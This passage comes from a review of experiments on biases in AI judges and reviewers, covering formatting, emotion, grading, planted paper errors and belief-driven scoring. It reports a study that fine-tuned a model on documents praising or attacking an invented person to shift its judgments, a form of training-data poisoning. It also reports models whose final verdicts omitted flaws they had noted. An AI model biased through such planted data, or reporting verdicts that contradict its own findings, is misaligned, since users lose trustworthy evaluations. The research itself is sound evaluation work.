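| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a far larger effect than position, since no judge's preference for a position exceeded 0.04 when the two answers were identical. People may find markdown easier to read, so Soumik also had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. The annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap for the most affected judges is wide.

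When the content is identical, even a slight preference about formatting can decide every verdict, so the scores don't measure how often formatting would make a bad answer win. The test also leaves out other kinds of style, such as formal versus casual register.

Soumik tried nine ways of correcting the judges. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A more elaborate method added a grading rubric, ran the prompt with the answers in both orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people's MT-Bench votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark, but it also raised the model's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73, which a developer who measured only agreement would have missed.

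The combined method also did badly on some LLMBar pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, lowering Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. One reason is that every LLMBar pair has a clear winner, so declaring a tie when the two answer orders produce different verdicts can discard a correct one. Step-by-step analysis alone was safer, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on these pairs from 74.0% to 87.0%.

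### Emotion in political arguments

The experiments so far mostly used edited answers to users' questions. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) tested arguments, many of them from British and German parliamentary debates. They collected 250 pairs in English and German, each with one emotional and one unemotional argument for the same side of an issue.

Chen and Eger tested whether emotion makes an argument more convincing by changing how emotional it was. Suppose readers find an emotional letter supporting the congestion charge more convincing than a calm letter supporting it. GPT-4o then rewrites the emotional letter with less emotion, and the readers compare the new version with the same calm letter. If they now prefer the calm letter, emotion had made the original more convincing. Chen and Eger also made the calm argument more emotional, then compared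 the two rewritten versions with each other. They never showed readers two versions of one argument side by side, because readers might then have answered according to their views on whether emotion *should* persuade them.

This study checked its rewrites better than CALM did. Three crowdworkers rated how similar each of 50 rewrites was in content to its original. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 4 means the same claims with minor differences. Other readers confirmed that the rewrites changed the strength of the emotion as intended.

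The readers' ranking stayed the same in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In one set of German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, emotion hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics need more factual evidence.

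Eleven LLMs, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, behaved much like the readers overall. They kept the same ranking in about 48% to 68% of comparisons, and for all but one, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But they were poor at predicting which individual arguments people would find more or less convincing after a change in emotion, and the best models' F1 scores were below 50 out of 100.

Between a third and half of the models' rankings changed, so Chen and Eger's figures don't quite support their conclusion that emotion leaves convincingness largely unaffected. Some of those changes may be noise. The researchers took a majority vote over five runs but didn't measure how often a second set of five runs would have given a different result. The more secure finding is that emotion usually helped in this experiment but mostly hurt in CALM and its rerun.

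The judging criteria may explain the difference. Chen and Eger's models had to choose the more convincing argument, and emotion can legitimately make a political speech more persuasive. CALM's judges chose the better explanation of a mathematical or scientific answer, where anger or fear has little use. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it included a sample explanation that mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A judge may therefore have no fixed bias for or against emotion that a developer could subtract from its scores.

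### Informal and non-native wording in student work

When an LLM grades student work, its sensitivity to wording can change a student's mark. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, split equally among mathematics, programming and essays. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of some non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both open models from 2024, then graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to deduct marks for grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

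| Change to the essay | Marks lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Marks lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant, although each average comes from only 20 essays. The largest significant loss in mathematics was 0.40 marks, for non-native phrasing graded by Qwen, and no loss in programming was significant. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to how subjective the task is. A grader can check that x = 4 whether the student wrote "subtract" or "take away", but an essay has no comparable answer to check.

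They also describe some of the effects as very large, citing a Cohen's *d* of 4.25 for informal essays graded by Llama. This statistic divides the average loss by how much the losses vary. Llama took off close to two marks nearly every time, so the variation was small and *d* was high. The average loss, 1.90 marks out of 10, is a better guide to what a student would experience.

The contrast between subjects also has a less worrying explanation. Putting a mathematical solution into slang usually leaves its numbers and steps intact, but an essay's claims depend on exact wording, so changing "may reduce" to "totally cuts" changes the claim. The researchers made the rewrites themselves and don't report that independent readers checked whether the essays still made the same argument. In mathematics, the models also gave nearly full marks to most answers, which left little room for differences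 to appear.

These losses are much larger than the effect of register in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where making plain scientific sentences more formal changed only 5.3% of verdicts. The judges in that experiment checked only for overclaiming. Jadhav and colleagues also changed register in the opposite direction, by making formal essays casual. Register may have little effect when a judge checks for one specific thing, and much more when it gives an essay a general mark.

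### Whether tone is a large cue or a small one

The rerun of CALM allows the most direct comparison between cues, because it tested the same judges on every cue and used the same measure throughout. The figures below are the lowest and highest excess within each group, in changed verdicts per hundred.

| Cue | Five LLM judges from 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
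| Invented citation on the better answer | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Order of the answers swapped | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Model names | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Note calling one assistant a software engineer | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

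Tone had the largest effect in this comparison. Half of the emotional rewrites were of the worse answer, where they changed almost nothing, so emotion in the better answer had nearly twice the effect shown in the table. The tests of tone and padding used different questions from the other tests, so small differences between rows are unreliable, but the different questions can't explain why tone had so much more effect than position or model names.

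Soumik's results suggest that formatting is another strong cue, but they can't be ranked against these because his pairs had equal content. Position used to be the best-known bias of LLM judges. It has become much less of a problem, as swapping the answers produced an excess of 37 verdicts per hundred for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The judges' response to emotion has not weakened.

Strong emotion therefore has a large effect on a judge's overall verdict when two answers are both correct. The evidence on political arguments is mixed, though emotion helps more often than it hurts. The size of the effect on judgments of soundness alone is still unknown, because none of these experiments combined strongly emotional rewrites with an instruction to judge only whether the reasons supported the claim. The angry congestion-charge argument would need that test, after people had confirmed that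 the rewrite kept its claims.

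## Experiments that change the argument and keep the presentation

Rewriting a text in an angry tone should leave its score for soundness unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't need to know what score it deserves. But an experimenter who weakens the argument has to show that the new version is worse. In the congestion-charge argument, changing "its driver pays nothing for the delay" to "its driver pays little for the delay" might weaken the case, but many readers would think it still stands, so a judge that kept its score would be hard to fault. The edit must also keep the style. And it must not contradict the rest of the text, because a judge could then catch it by comparing two sentences without following the reasoning.

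These demands help explain why researchers test for reactions to tone more often than for reactions to broken arguments. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had this difficulty when they checked their edits to research papers. One of them read ten examples of each type of harmless edit, such as a switch from American to British spelling, and found that none changed the meaning. Three postgraduate researchers judged whether the harmful edits damaged a paper's soundness. They concluded that 90% did, but their agreement score was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found some edits ambiguous, such as adding the word "significant", which may or may not make a statistical claim.

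Writing down the exact error makes such judgments easier to check. For *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a lawyer's answers in a simulated court hearing. Each answer contained one of ten kinds of fallacy or factual mistake. People reviewed each answer along with a statement of what was wrong with it.

### Broken logic in research papers

Dycke and Gurevych tested automatic reviewers, which are programs that write reviews of research papers. In their account, a paper's logic is a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, the contributions the paper claims to make. A finding is sound only if every conclusion beneath it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and its results.

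GPT-4o-mini extracted this hierarchy from each paper and broke one link at a time, starting with the paper's most important finding:

| Level | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or removes a condition | A model that beat two groups of rivals now beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments did not produce | A 5% gain in accuracy comes with a further claim of 7% |
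| Result | Weakens or negates a result that a conclusion needs | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

The model then carried each change through the paper's text, tables and captions. Another model, Phi-4, made four neutral versions of each paper by changing the spelling, changing the layout, switching between active and passive sentences, or adding small grammar mistakes. The final set had 133 accepted papers from AI and language-technology conferences, with 391 broken versions and 540 neutral ones.

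The researchers ranked twelve reviewing systems. Most were prompts for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models or Phi-4, which are all old models now. The others were TreeReviewer, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, whose developers trained them on peer reviews.

The researchers compared the review of each edited version with the review of the original on three measures: the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. They didn't check whether each review mentioned the planted error, because a good reviewer may leave out a real flaw when the paper has worse problems. Suppose a system gives the original a 7, the neutral versions 6.8 on average, and the broken versions 6.7. The neutral edits lowered the score by 0.2, so only 0.1 of the 0.3 drop for the broken versions could be a response to the broken logic.

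None of the systems showed a significant difference between broken and neutral versions on any of the three measures. To compare systems, the researchers divided the difference by how much the neutral edits moved the reviews. This scaled difference averaged 0.126 standard deviations across the three measures for Reviewer2, the most affected system, and 0.078 for GPT-4.1 with a generic prompt.

To check that their measures could detect a good reviewer, they built an artificial reviewer. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and for broken versions it added a comment about the planted error and lowered the score. Its reviews of the original and broken versions differed significantly on all three measures, by an average of 1.702 standard deviations.

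That check shows that the method would detect a system that caught every error, but not that it would detect one that caught only a few. Real reviews vary far more than paraphrases of a single review. After neutral edits, only 27% to 57% of the statements in the old and new reviews appeared in both, depending on the system, so a system that caught one error in five could produce a difference too small to stand out. The result rules out a strong response to broken logic in these systems, but they may still have caught some errors.

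### Planted errors and newer models

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) gave 115 of the broken papers to newer systems and counted how often the review listed the planted error as a weakness. Three systems running on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, listed it in 15% to 21% of cases. ProReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to log claims and open questions as it reads, listed it in 27%. Broken logic therefore affects some reviews, but even the best system missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

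Other tests used different errors and stronger models. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments in papers from eight fields. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, into 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

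| Test | Reviewing system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | AI-Scientist-v2, using Qwen3.5-397B | 21% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, using Qwen3-8B | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, whole paper in one prompt | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, one passage at a time | 71.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% |
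| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same prompt | 11.9% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71% |
| Litvak | Gemini 3 Flash | 36% |

GPT-5.5 finds well over half of the planted errors in all three of the tests that included it, so the 2025 result doesn't describe the best current models. But none of these tests gave GPT-5.5 the papers that Dycke and Gurevych edited, so they don't directly contradict that result. Many of the errors in these tests also differ in kind from the ones Dycke and Gurevych planted. A reviewer can catch percentages that add up to more than 100, or a misquoted source, without judging whether a conclusion follows from the results.

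Errors that a language model has selected may also be unusually easy for language models to find. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash proposed the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded those that looked like typos or did not seem wrong. The researchers audited 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid. They acknowledge that the set may still favor mistakes that stand out to language models.

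A reviewer can find more errors just by making more comments. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues, however, ran their systems on unedited papers and report false-positive rates below 10% for most of the systems, so false alarms probably don't explain GPT-5.5's results in that study.

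Missing information was the hardest to catch. The seven of Litvak's errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every data exclusion. Older open models miss other kinds of errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Pixtral-Large found about 70% of invalid statistical claims, but neither it nor Qwen2.5-VL ever caught a reversed trend.

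### Hollow, flawed and enriched ideas

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, changed both the style and the substance of research ideas. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, has 600 ideas from published papers, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 variants of each. Some variants change only the wording, for instance by adding grand claims or overconfidence. Others change the idea. Hollow variants remove the supporting detail but keep the persuasive wording, flawed variants add a logical weakness, and enriched variants add substance. Four variants combine several changes, such as a logical flaw stated with great confidence.

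The judges scored each idea for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity, and the researchers summarized the scores with three measures. The results below are averages for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged the ideas with and without background literature.

| Measure | Definition | Direct judging | With the style module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Average gap between the scores of a restyled idea and a paraphrase | 0.566 | 0.501 |
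| Substance Recognition Rate | Share of pairs in which the better version gets the higher score | 0.504 | 0.759 |
| Adversarial Win Rate | Share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain words outscores a weak one in persuasive words | 0.554 | 0.899 |

The style module is a small model that processes the idea before the judge does. Its output gives the judge the kind of style detected, how far the wording is from neutral, and a warning not to reward the style.

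A Substance Recognition Rate of 0.504 may reflect ties rather than guessing, because a tie counts as a failure. Each pair compares an enriched idea with a plain one, or a plain idea with a hollow or flawed one, and the better idea must score strictly higher. Suppose a judge ranks 50 pairs correctly, gives 45 pairs equal scores, and reverses 5. Its rate is 0.50, the same as expected from tossing a coin for every pair, but when it expresses a preference it is right ten times as often as it is wrong.

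Ties seem to have been common for some judges. Without background literature, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.02, far below the 0.5 that random rankings without ties would give. It must have tied most pairs or consistently ranked the weaker idea higher, and the measure doesn't show which. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.86, while the much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.51. Because scores varied so widely, the average of 0.504 doesn't describe a typical judge.

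The Style Bias Index can overstate a judge's style bias. Its published formula subtracts the plain version's score from both the restyled and the paraphrased version's, but these subtractions cancel out, so the index measures only the size of the gap between the two. Random variation in a judge's scores makes this gap larger even if the judge has no preference about style. Of the five qualities, clarity had the largest gap, 1.185 points, and a wordy or grandiose description can really be less clear. If the five qualities count equally, clarity accounts for about two-fifths of the average.

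Human reviewers found that over 90% of the variants that change only style preserved the original idea. The researchers report no such check on the hollow, flawed and enriched variants. If DeepSeek-V3 failed to introduce a real flaw, a judge would be correct to give the flawed variant the same score as the original. Enriched ideas may also be longer, so a judge that rewards length could appear to recognize substance.

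The module's large gains may not carry over to different material. It was trained on 2,000 examples of the same kinds of edit that the benchmark uses, so it may have learned to recognize how DeepSeek-V3 writes a hollow or flawed idea and to pass that clue to the judge. The results are consistent with this, because the module greatly improved the detection of weak ideas but barely reduced the effect of style, which it was designed to do. Testing it on flaws written by people, or by a model it has not encountered, would show whether the improvement carries over.

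The title *Style Wins, Substance Loses* also overstates the results for direct judging. The judges did slightly better when the weaker idea had persuasive wording (0.554) than in the ordinary comparisons of substance (0.504). The two measures use different pairs, but the results give no sign that persuasive wording generally led the judges to prefer weaker ideas.

### A plausible explanation for a wrong answer

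In ordinary use, a judge often assesses an answer together with an explanation for it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the explanation affects the judgment of 14 judges that can read images, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received an image, a question and a proposed answer, without being told the correct answer. The researchers changed only the explanation, which GPT-5.4 mini had written to support the proposed answer. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

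| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An explanation made the judges accept more wrong answers, but it made them accept more correct ones too. There are two different ways for a judge to get worse at catching errors. It can lower its standard, like a teacher who moves the pass mark from 60 to 50, or it can lose some of its ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates them:

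$$d' = z(W) - z(C) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(C)]$$

Here W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and C is the share of correct answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily.

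When these formulas are applied to the averages in the table, adding a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but leaves d′ almost unchanged, at 0.61 compared with 0.54. Cai and colleagues calculated both numbers for each judge and found the same pattern. The average c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero. The explanations therefore lowered the judges' standard without clearly affecting their ability to discriminate.

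Tone doesn't explain the shift. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, and had no more effect on average than a plain justification. Techniques with stronger rhetoric did not have larger effects. The content did matter, because generic text written as an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges were responding to reasons that fitted the answer, but not checking those reasons well enough against the image. A judge that did check them should have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since the explanation gave it more claims to test.

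Little of this showed in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points while the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points. The effect averaged about 20 points for the open judges and 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the benefit varied by model. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

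Stricter instructions can also make models reject too many sound proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could judge if the experiments planned in a research proposal would properly test its hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 74% of the proposals that human reviewers had scored low for soundness and 92% of those scored high. A prompt telling them to reject unless the proposal was clearly strong cut these figures to 20% and 36%. By the same formulas, applied to these averages, c rose from −1.02 to 0.60, meaning the models were more inclined to reject, but d′ fell from 0.75 to 0.49, meaning they were worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

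Those reviewers had read the full papers, including results the models did not receive. But the ordinary prompt still led to 65% false approvals on a subset that experts had labeled from the proposals alone.

GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 good proposals. The model was much less sensitive to subtler problems, sometimes even when it had flagged them. One proposal for a more efficient speech system included no measurement of efficiency. GPT-5.4 described the omission as important but still approved the proposal. Similarly, ProReviewer recorded some planted errors in its log but left them out of its final review. A judge's score can therefore fail to reflect a flaw identified in its own reasoning.

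### Fallacies and missing premises

Fallacies directly test whether a judge follows an argument, because the conclusion may be true and the wording fluent even though the reasons don't support it. Nguyen and colleagues planted faulty reasoning in papers, including circular arguments and invalid implications. GPT-5.5 caught 60% of these errors when it read the whole paper at once and 70% (uncertainty range 64% to 83%) when it read one passage at a time, while Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught 10%. The introduction to their study also gives a much lower starting figure of 36.8%, so the gain from reading in passages is uncertain.

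Models and people seem to miss different fallacies. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), both rated the logic of online comments. The models rated fallacious comments highest when they appealed to nature or tradition, for example by arguing that a practice must be good because it is old. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations and to false dilemmas, which present two options as if there were no others. The models gave false dilemmas low ratings, and both groups rated slippery-slope arguments low. Labels naming a comment's source swayed people more than they swayed the models.

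A missing premise can be harder to notice than a bad one. *LogicGraph* (2026) uses formal logic puzzles, so a program can check whether each step is valid. In one example, the model QwQ-32B had to show that a machine is "controlled". It stated that the machine was operational and had dispensers but left out the rule connecting those facts to the conclusion. The program rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it, apparently by supplying the rule themselves.

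This is one worked example, so it doesn't show how often judges make the mistake. Filling a gap is also normal when reading everyday arguments, which leave many premises unstated. It becomes an error when the task is to check each step, or when the text contradicts the premise the judge supplies. A judge that assumed the congestion charge was high enough to change drivers' plans would pass the broken argument, even though the text states that most drivers would hardly notice the charge.

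## Experiments that reverse the position and keep the quality of the argument

An LLM judge that can detect a broken inference may still give a sound argument a lower score because of its conclusion. To measure this effect, an experimenter has to reverse a text's position while keeping the argument equally good. It is hard to guarantee that the original and reversed versions of the congestion-charge argument are equally good. Researchers avoid this problem by building both sides from the same template, or by testing single sentences that contain no reasons.

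### Claims that differ by one negation

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) used both methods. It covers 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about a group. The arguments for and against a claim match in structure and range from one bare sentence to a well-crafted case. Fifteen LLM judges scored how persuasive the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7.

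The result is clearest for the bare sentences. The judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Its explanation for the 6 cited "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1, since neither gives any reason to believe it.

Five points is an extreme case. Averaged over the harmful claims, the negated version led the original by these amounts:

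| Judge | Lead of the negated claim (points) |
|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 |

The largest average gap in the study was 3.4 points, more than half the scale's range, for the open model Tulu 3 8B on misinformation. Most of the judges are small, and none is a leading model of 2026, but the gap did not appear to shrink with model size. DeepSeek V3.2, far larger than the other open models in the table, had the second-largest gap, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a wider gap than the 7-billion one.

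Well-written arguments scored 1 or 2 when they went against a model's training, while bare assertions that agreed with it could score 6 or 7.

Zahraei and colleagues also read eight models' explanations for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. 88% of these explanations described the text as lacking evidence but justified the high score anyway, usually on the grounds that the claim was true. One model gave a 6 to a sentence about sexual orientation, calling it a "generally accepted truth" that "lacks supporting evidence". The other 12% cited support that was not in the sentence, mostly a vague scientific consensus and occasionally a named study.

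The same method can show whether a model favors some social groups over others. The researchers changed only the group named in a bare claim and compared the scores. Models that refused to rank groups when asked directly still gave these nearly identical sentences different scores.

### Essays, speeches and documents

One-sentence claims are odd to rate for persuasiveness, so the researchers ran three more tests on seven models, using 100 misinformation claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the first, the judge graded well-written essays with the same structure but different conclusions. In the second, it scored two debaters whose speeches also had the same structure, and the researchers swapped the debaters' positions to rule out an effect of order. In the third, a fact-checking task, the judge received an authoritative document that supported a false claim, and the researchers counted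 how often the judge followed its own belief instead of the document.

Four models have results for all three:

| Judge | Change in essay score for a harmful conclusion | Lead of the debater on the true side | Document overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

*The essay and debate figures are in points and cover the harmful claims. The last column covers misinformation.*

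Models differ widely, and a model's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another. Llama 3.1 8B graded essays almost without regard to their conclusions, yet it overrode the document nearly as often as Gemma did. Testing it only as an essay grader would not have revealed this.

The fact-checking results are also the hardest to classify as errors. If a user wants to know whether a claim is true, a judge that ignores a document endorsing misinformation gives a useful answer. It is wrong only if the user asked whether the document supports the claim.

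### Prompt wording and stages of training

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompt wordings, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the effect for harmful claims or misinformation. Explicit instructions to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions and left it unchanged or narrowed it in the rest. Asking for written reasoning also sometimes widened the gap. In debates about harmful claims, it raised OLMo's preference for the true side from 0.36 points to 2.86.

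The researchers then looked for when in training the gap appears. Tulu 3 suits this purpose because its developers trained it in three stages and released a version after each one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

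| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.76 to 1.99 | 2.40 to 2.44 |
| After DPO | 2.34 to 2.44 | 3.07 to 3.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.38 to 2.48 | 2.97 to 3.42 |

*Each cell gives the lowest and highest gap among the four prompt wordings.*

The gap was already large after the first stage, grew by about a third on misinformation during DPO, and then barely changed. Prompt wording mattered much less than training stage. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the cause lies in the training data, not the method, because the pattern survives all three stages. But each stage changed both the data and the method, so the pattern's survival doesn't show which is responsible. Training a model with DPO on pairs unrelated to harmful or false claims would help separate the two.

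### The objection that true claims deserve higher scores

A defender of these judges could say that most users want them to rank a correct answer above a false one, and that developers train models to do so. Bleach cannot cure COVID-19, for example, and someone who believed otherwise might die. Persuasiveness also depends partly on truth, because an informed reader is easier to persuade of something true.

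Whether this defence works depends on what the judge is asked to assess. A judge that has to pick the true sentence should favor the second one about bleach. But these judges had to rate persuasiveness, and one of the prompts told them to ignore whether they agreed. The human raters gave both sentences the same score, so people could follow the task. Most of the models' explanations noted the missing evidence, which also suggests the task was clear.

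Separating an argument's quality from its position also matters in practice. If a judge's score reflects only whether the conclusion matches the answer the judge would have given anyway, it gives the user no information about the argument, and the user could have got that answer by asking for it directly.

To show that belief causes the higher scores, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom nothing is true or false. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 criticizing him. After the positive training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. After the negative training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7.

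The average changes are much smaller than the changes in these examples. In the prompt wordings with reported figures, positive training raised the score for bare praise by about 1.2 points and lowered the score for strong criticism by about 1.1. Negative training raised the score for bare criticism by 1.3 points and lowered the score for bare praise by 1.7. The starting scores in the examples are also erratic. "Soriel Anvik is smart" began at 1 and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" at 7, before the model had any information about Anvik. Some of the six-point changes may therefore be swings in an unstable score.

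The training was also extreme. The model trained to be negative about Anvik made 500 passes through its documents, about 418,000 readings in all. So much repetition can damage a model's general abilities, including its ability to follow the instruction to judge only rhetoric. But the positive run made only 40 passes and trained only a small set of added weights, and it still moved the averages by more than a point. The shifts also went in opposite directions after opposite training, which general damage wouldn't produce. The experiment is good evidence that training content can change how this one small model scores arguments. We don't know whether a large model's scores would shift as much if a few hundred such documents were mixed in among billions.

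The experiment answers only part of the objection. A thousand documents praising Anvik give a model evidence that the praise is true, so even a judge that did its best to reward truth would shift in the same way. The experiment does show that what a judge treats as true can come from the documents its developers choose to train it on. The researchers warn that someone could train a model on documents that praise a company, and its scores would then favor arguments for that company.

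### Judges that reject the answer key

The objection has less force when the prompt tells the judge what to count as correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked only whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the original reference was Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who never played football.

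Each reference came with two candidates, one that matched it and one that matched the other reference. A judge that followed the instructions would therefore be right equally often with true and false references. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where most judges did worst:

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, random false reference | Points lost, plausible false reference |
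|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 |

GPT-4o could have scored near 50% without guessing. Half the candidates matched the false reference and half did not, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would score 50%. The most common error in the study was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. A judge could make this error by requiring an answer to be both true and in agreement with the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 36.2%, so it must have accepted more than a quarter of the true answers, even though they contradicted the reference it was given.

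Two other results support the view that the judge's own beliefs cause the loss of accuracy. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller on questions whose answers change quickly, about which a model has less settled knowledge.

Prompting helped GPT-4o only a little. A stricter instruction cut its loss on SciQ with random references from 48.7 points to 34.1, but step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss on all four question sets. Training a model to reason seems to work better than prompting it to, since the thinking version of Qwen3 30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

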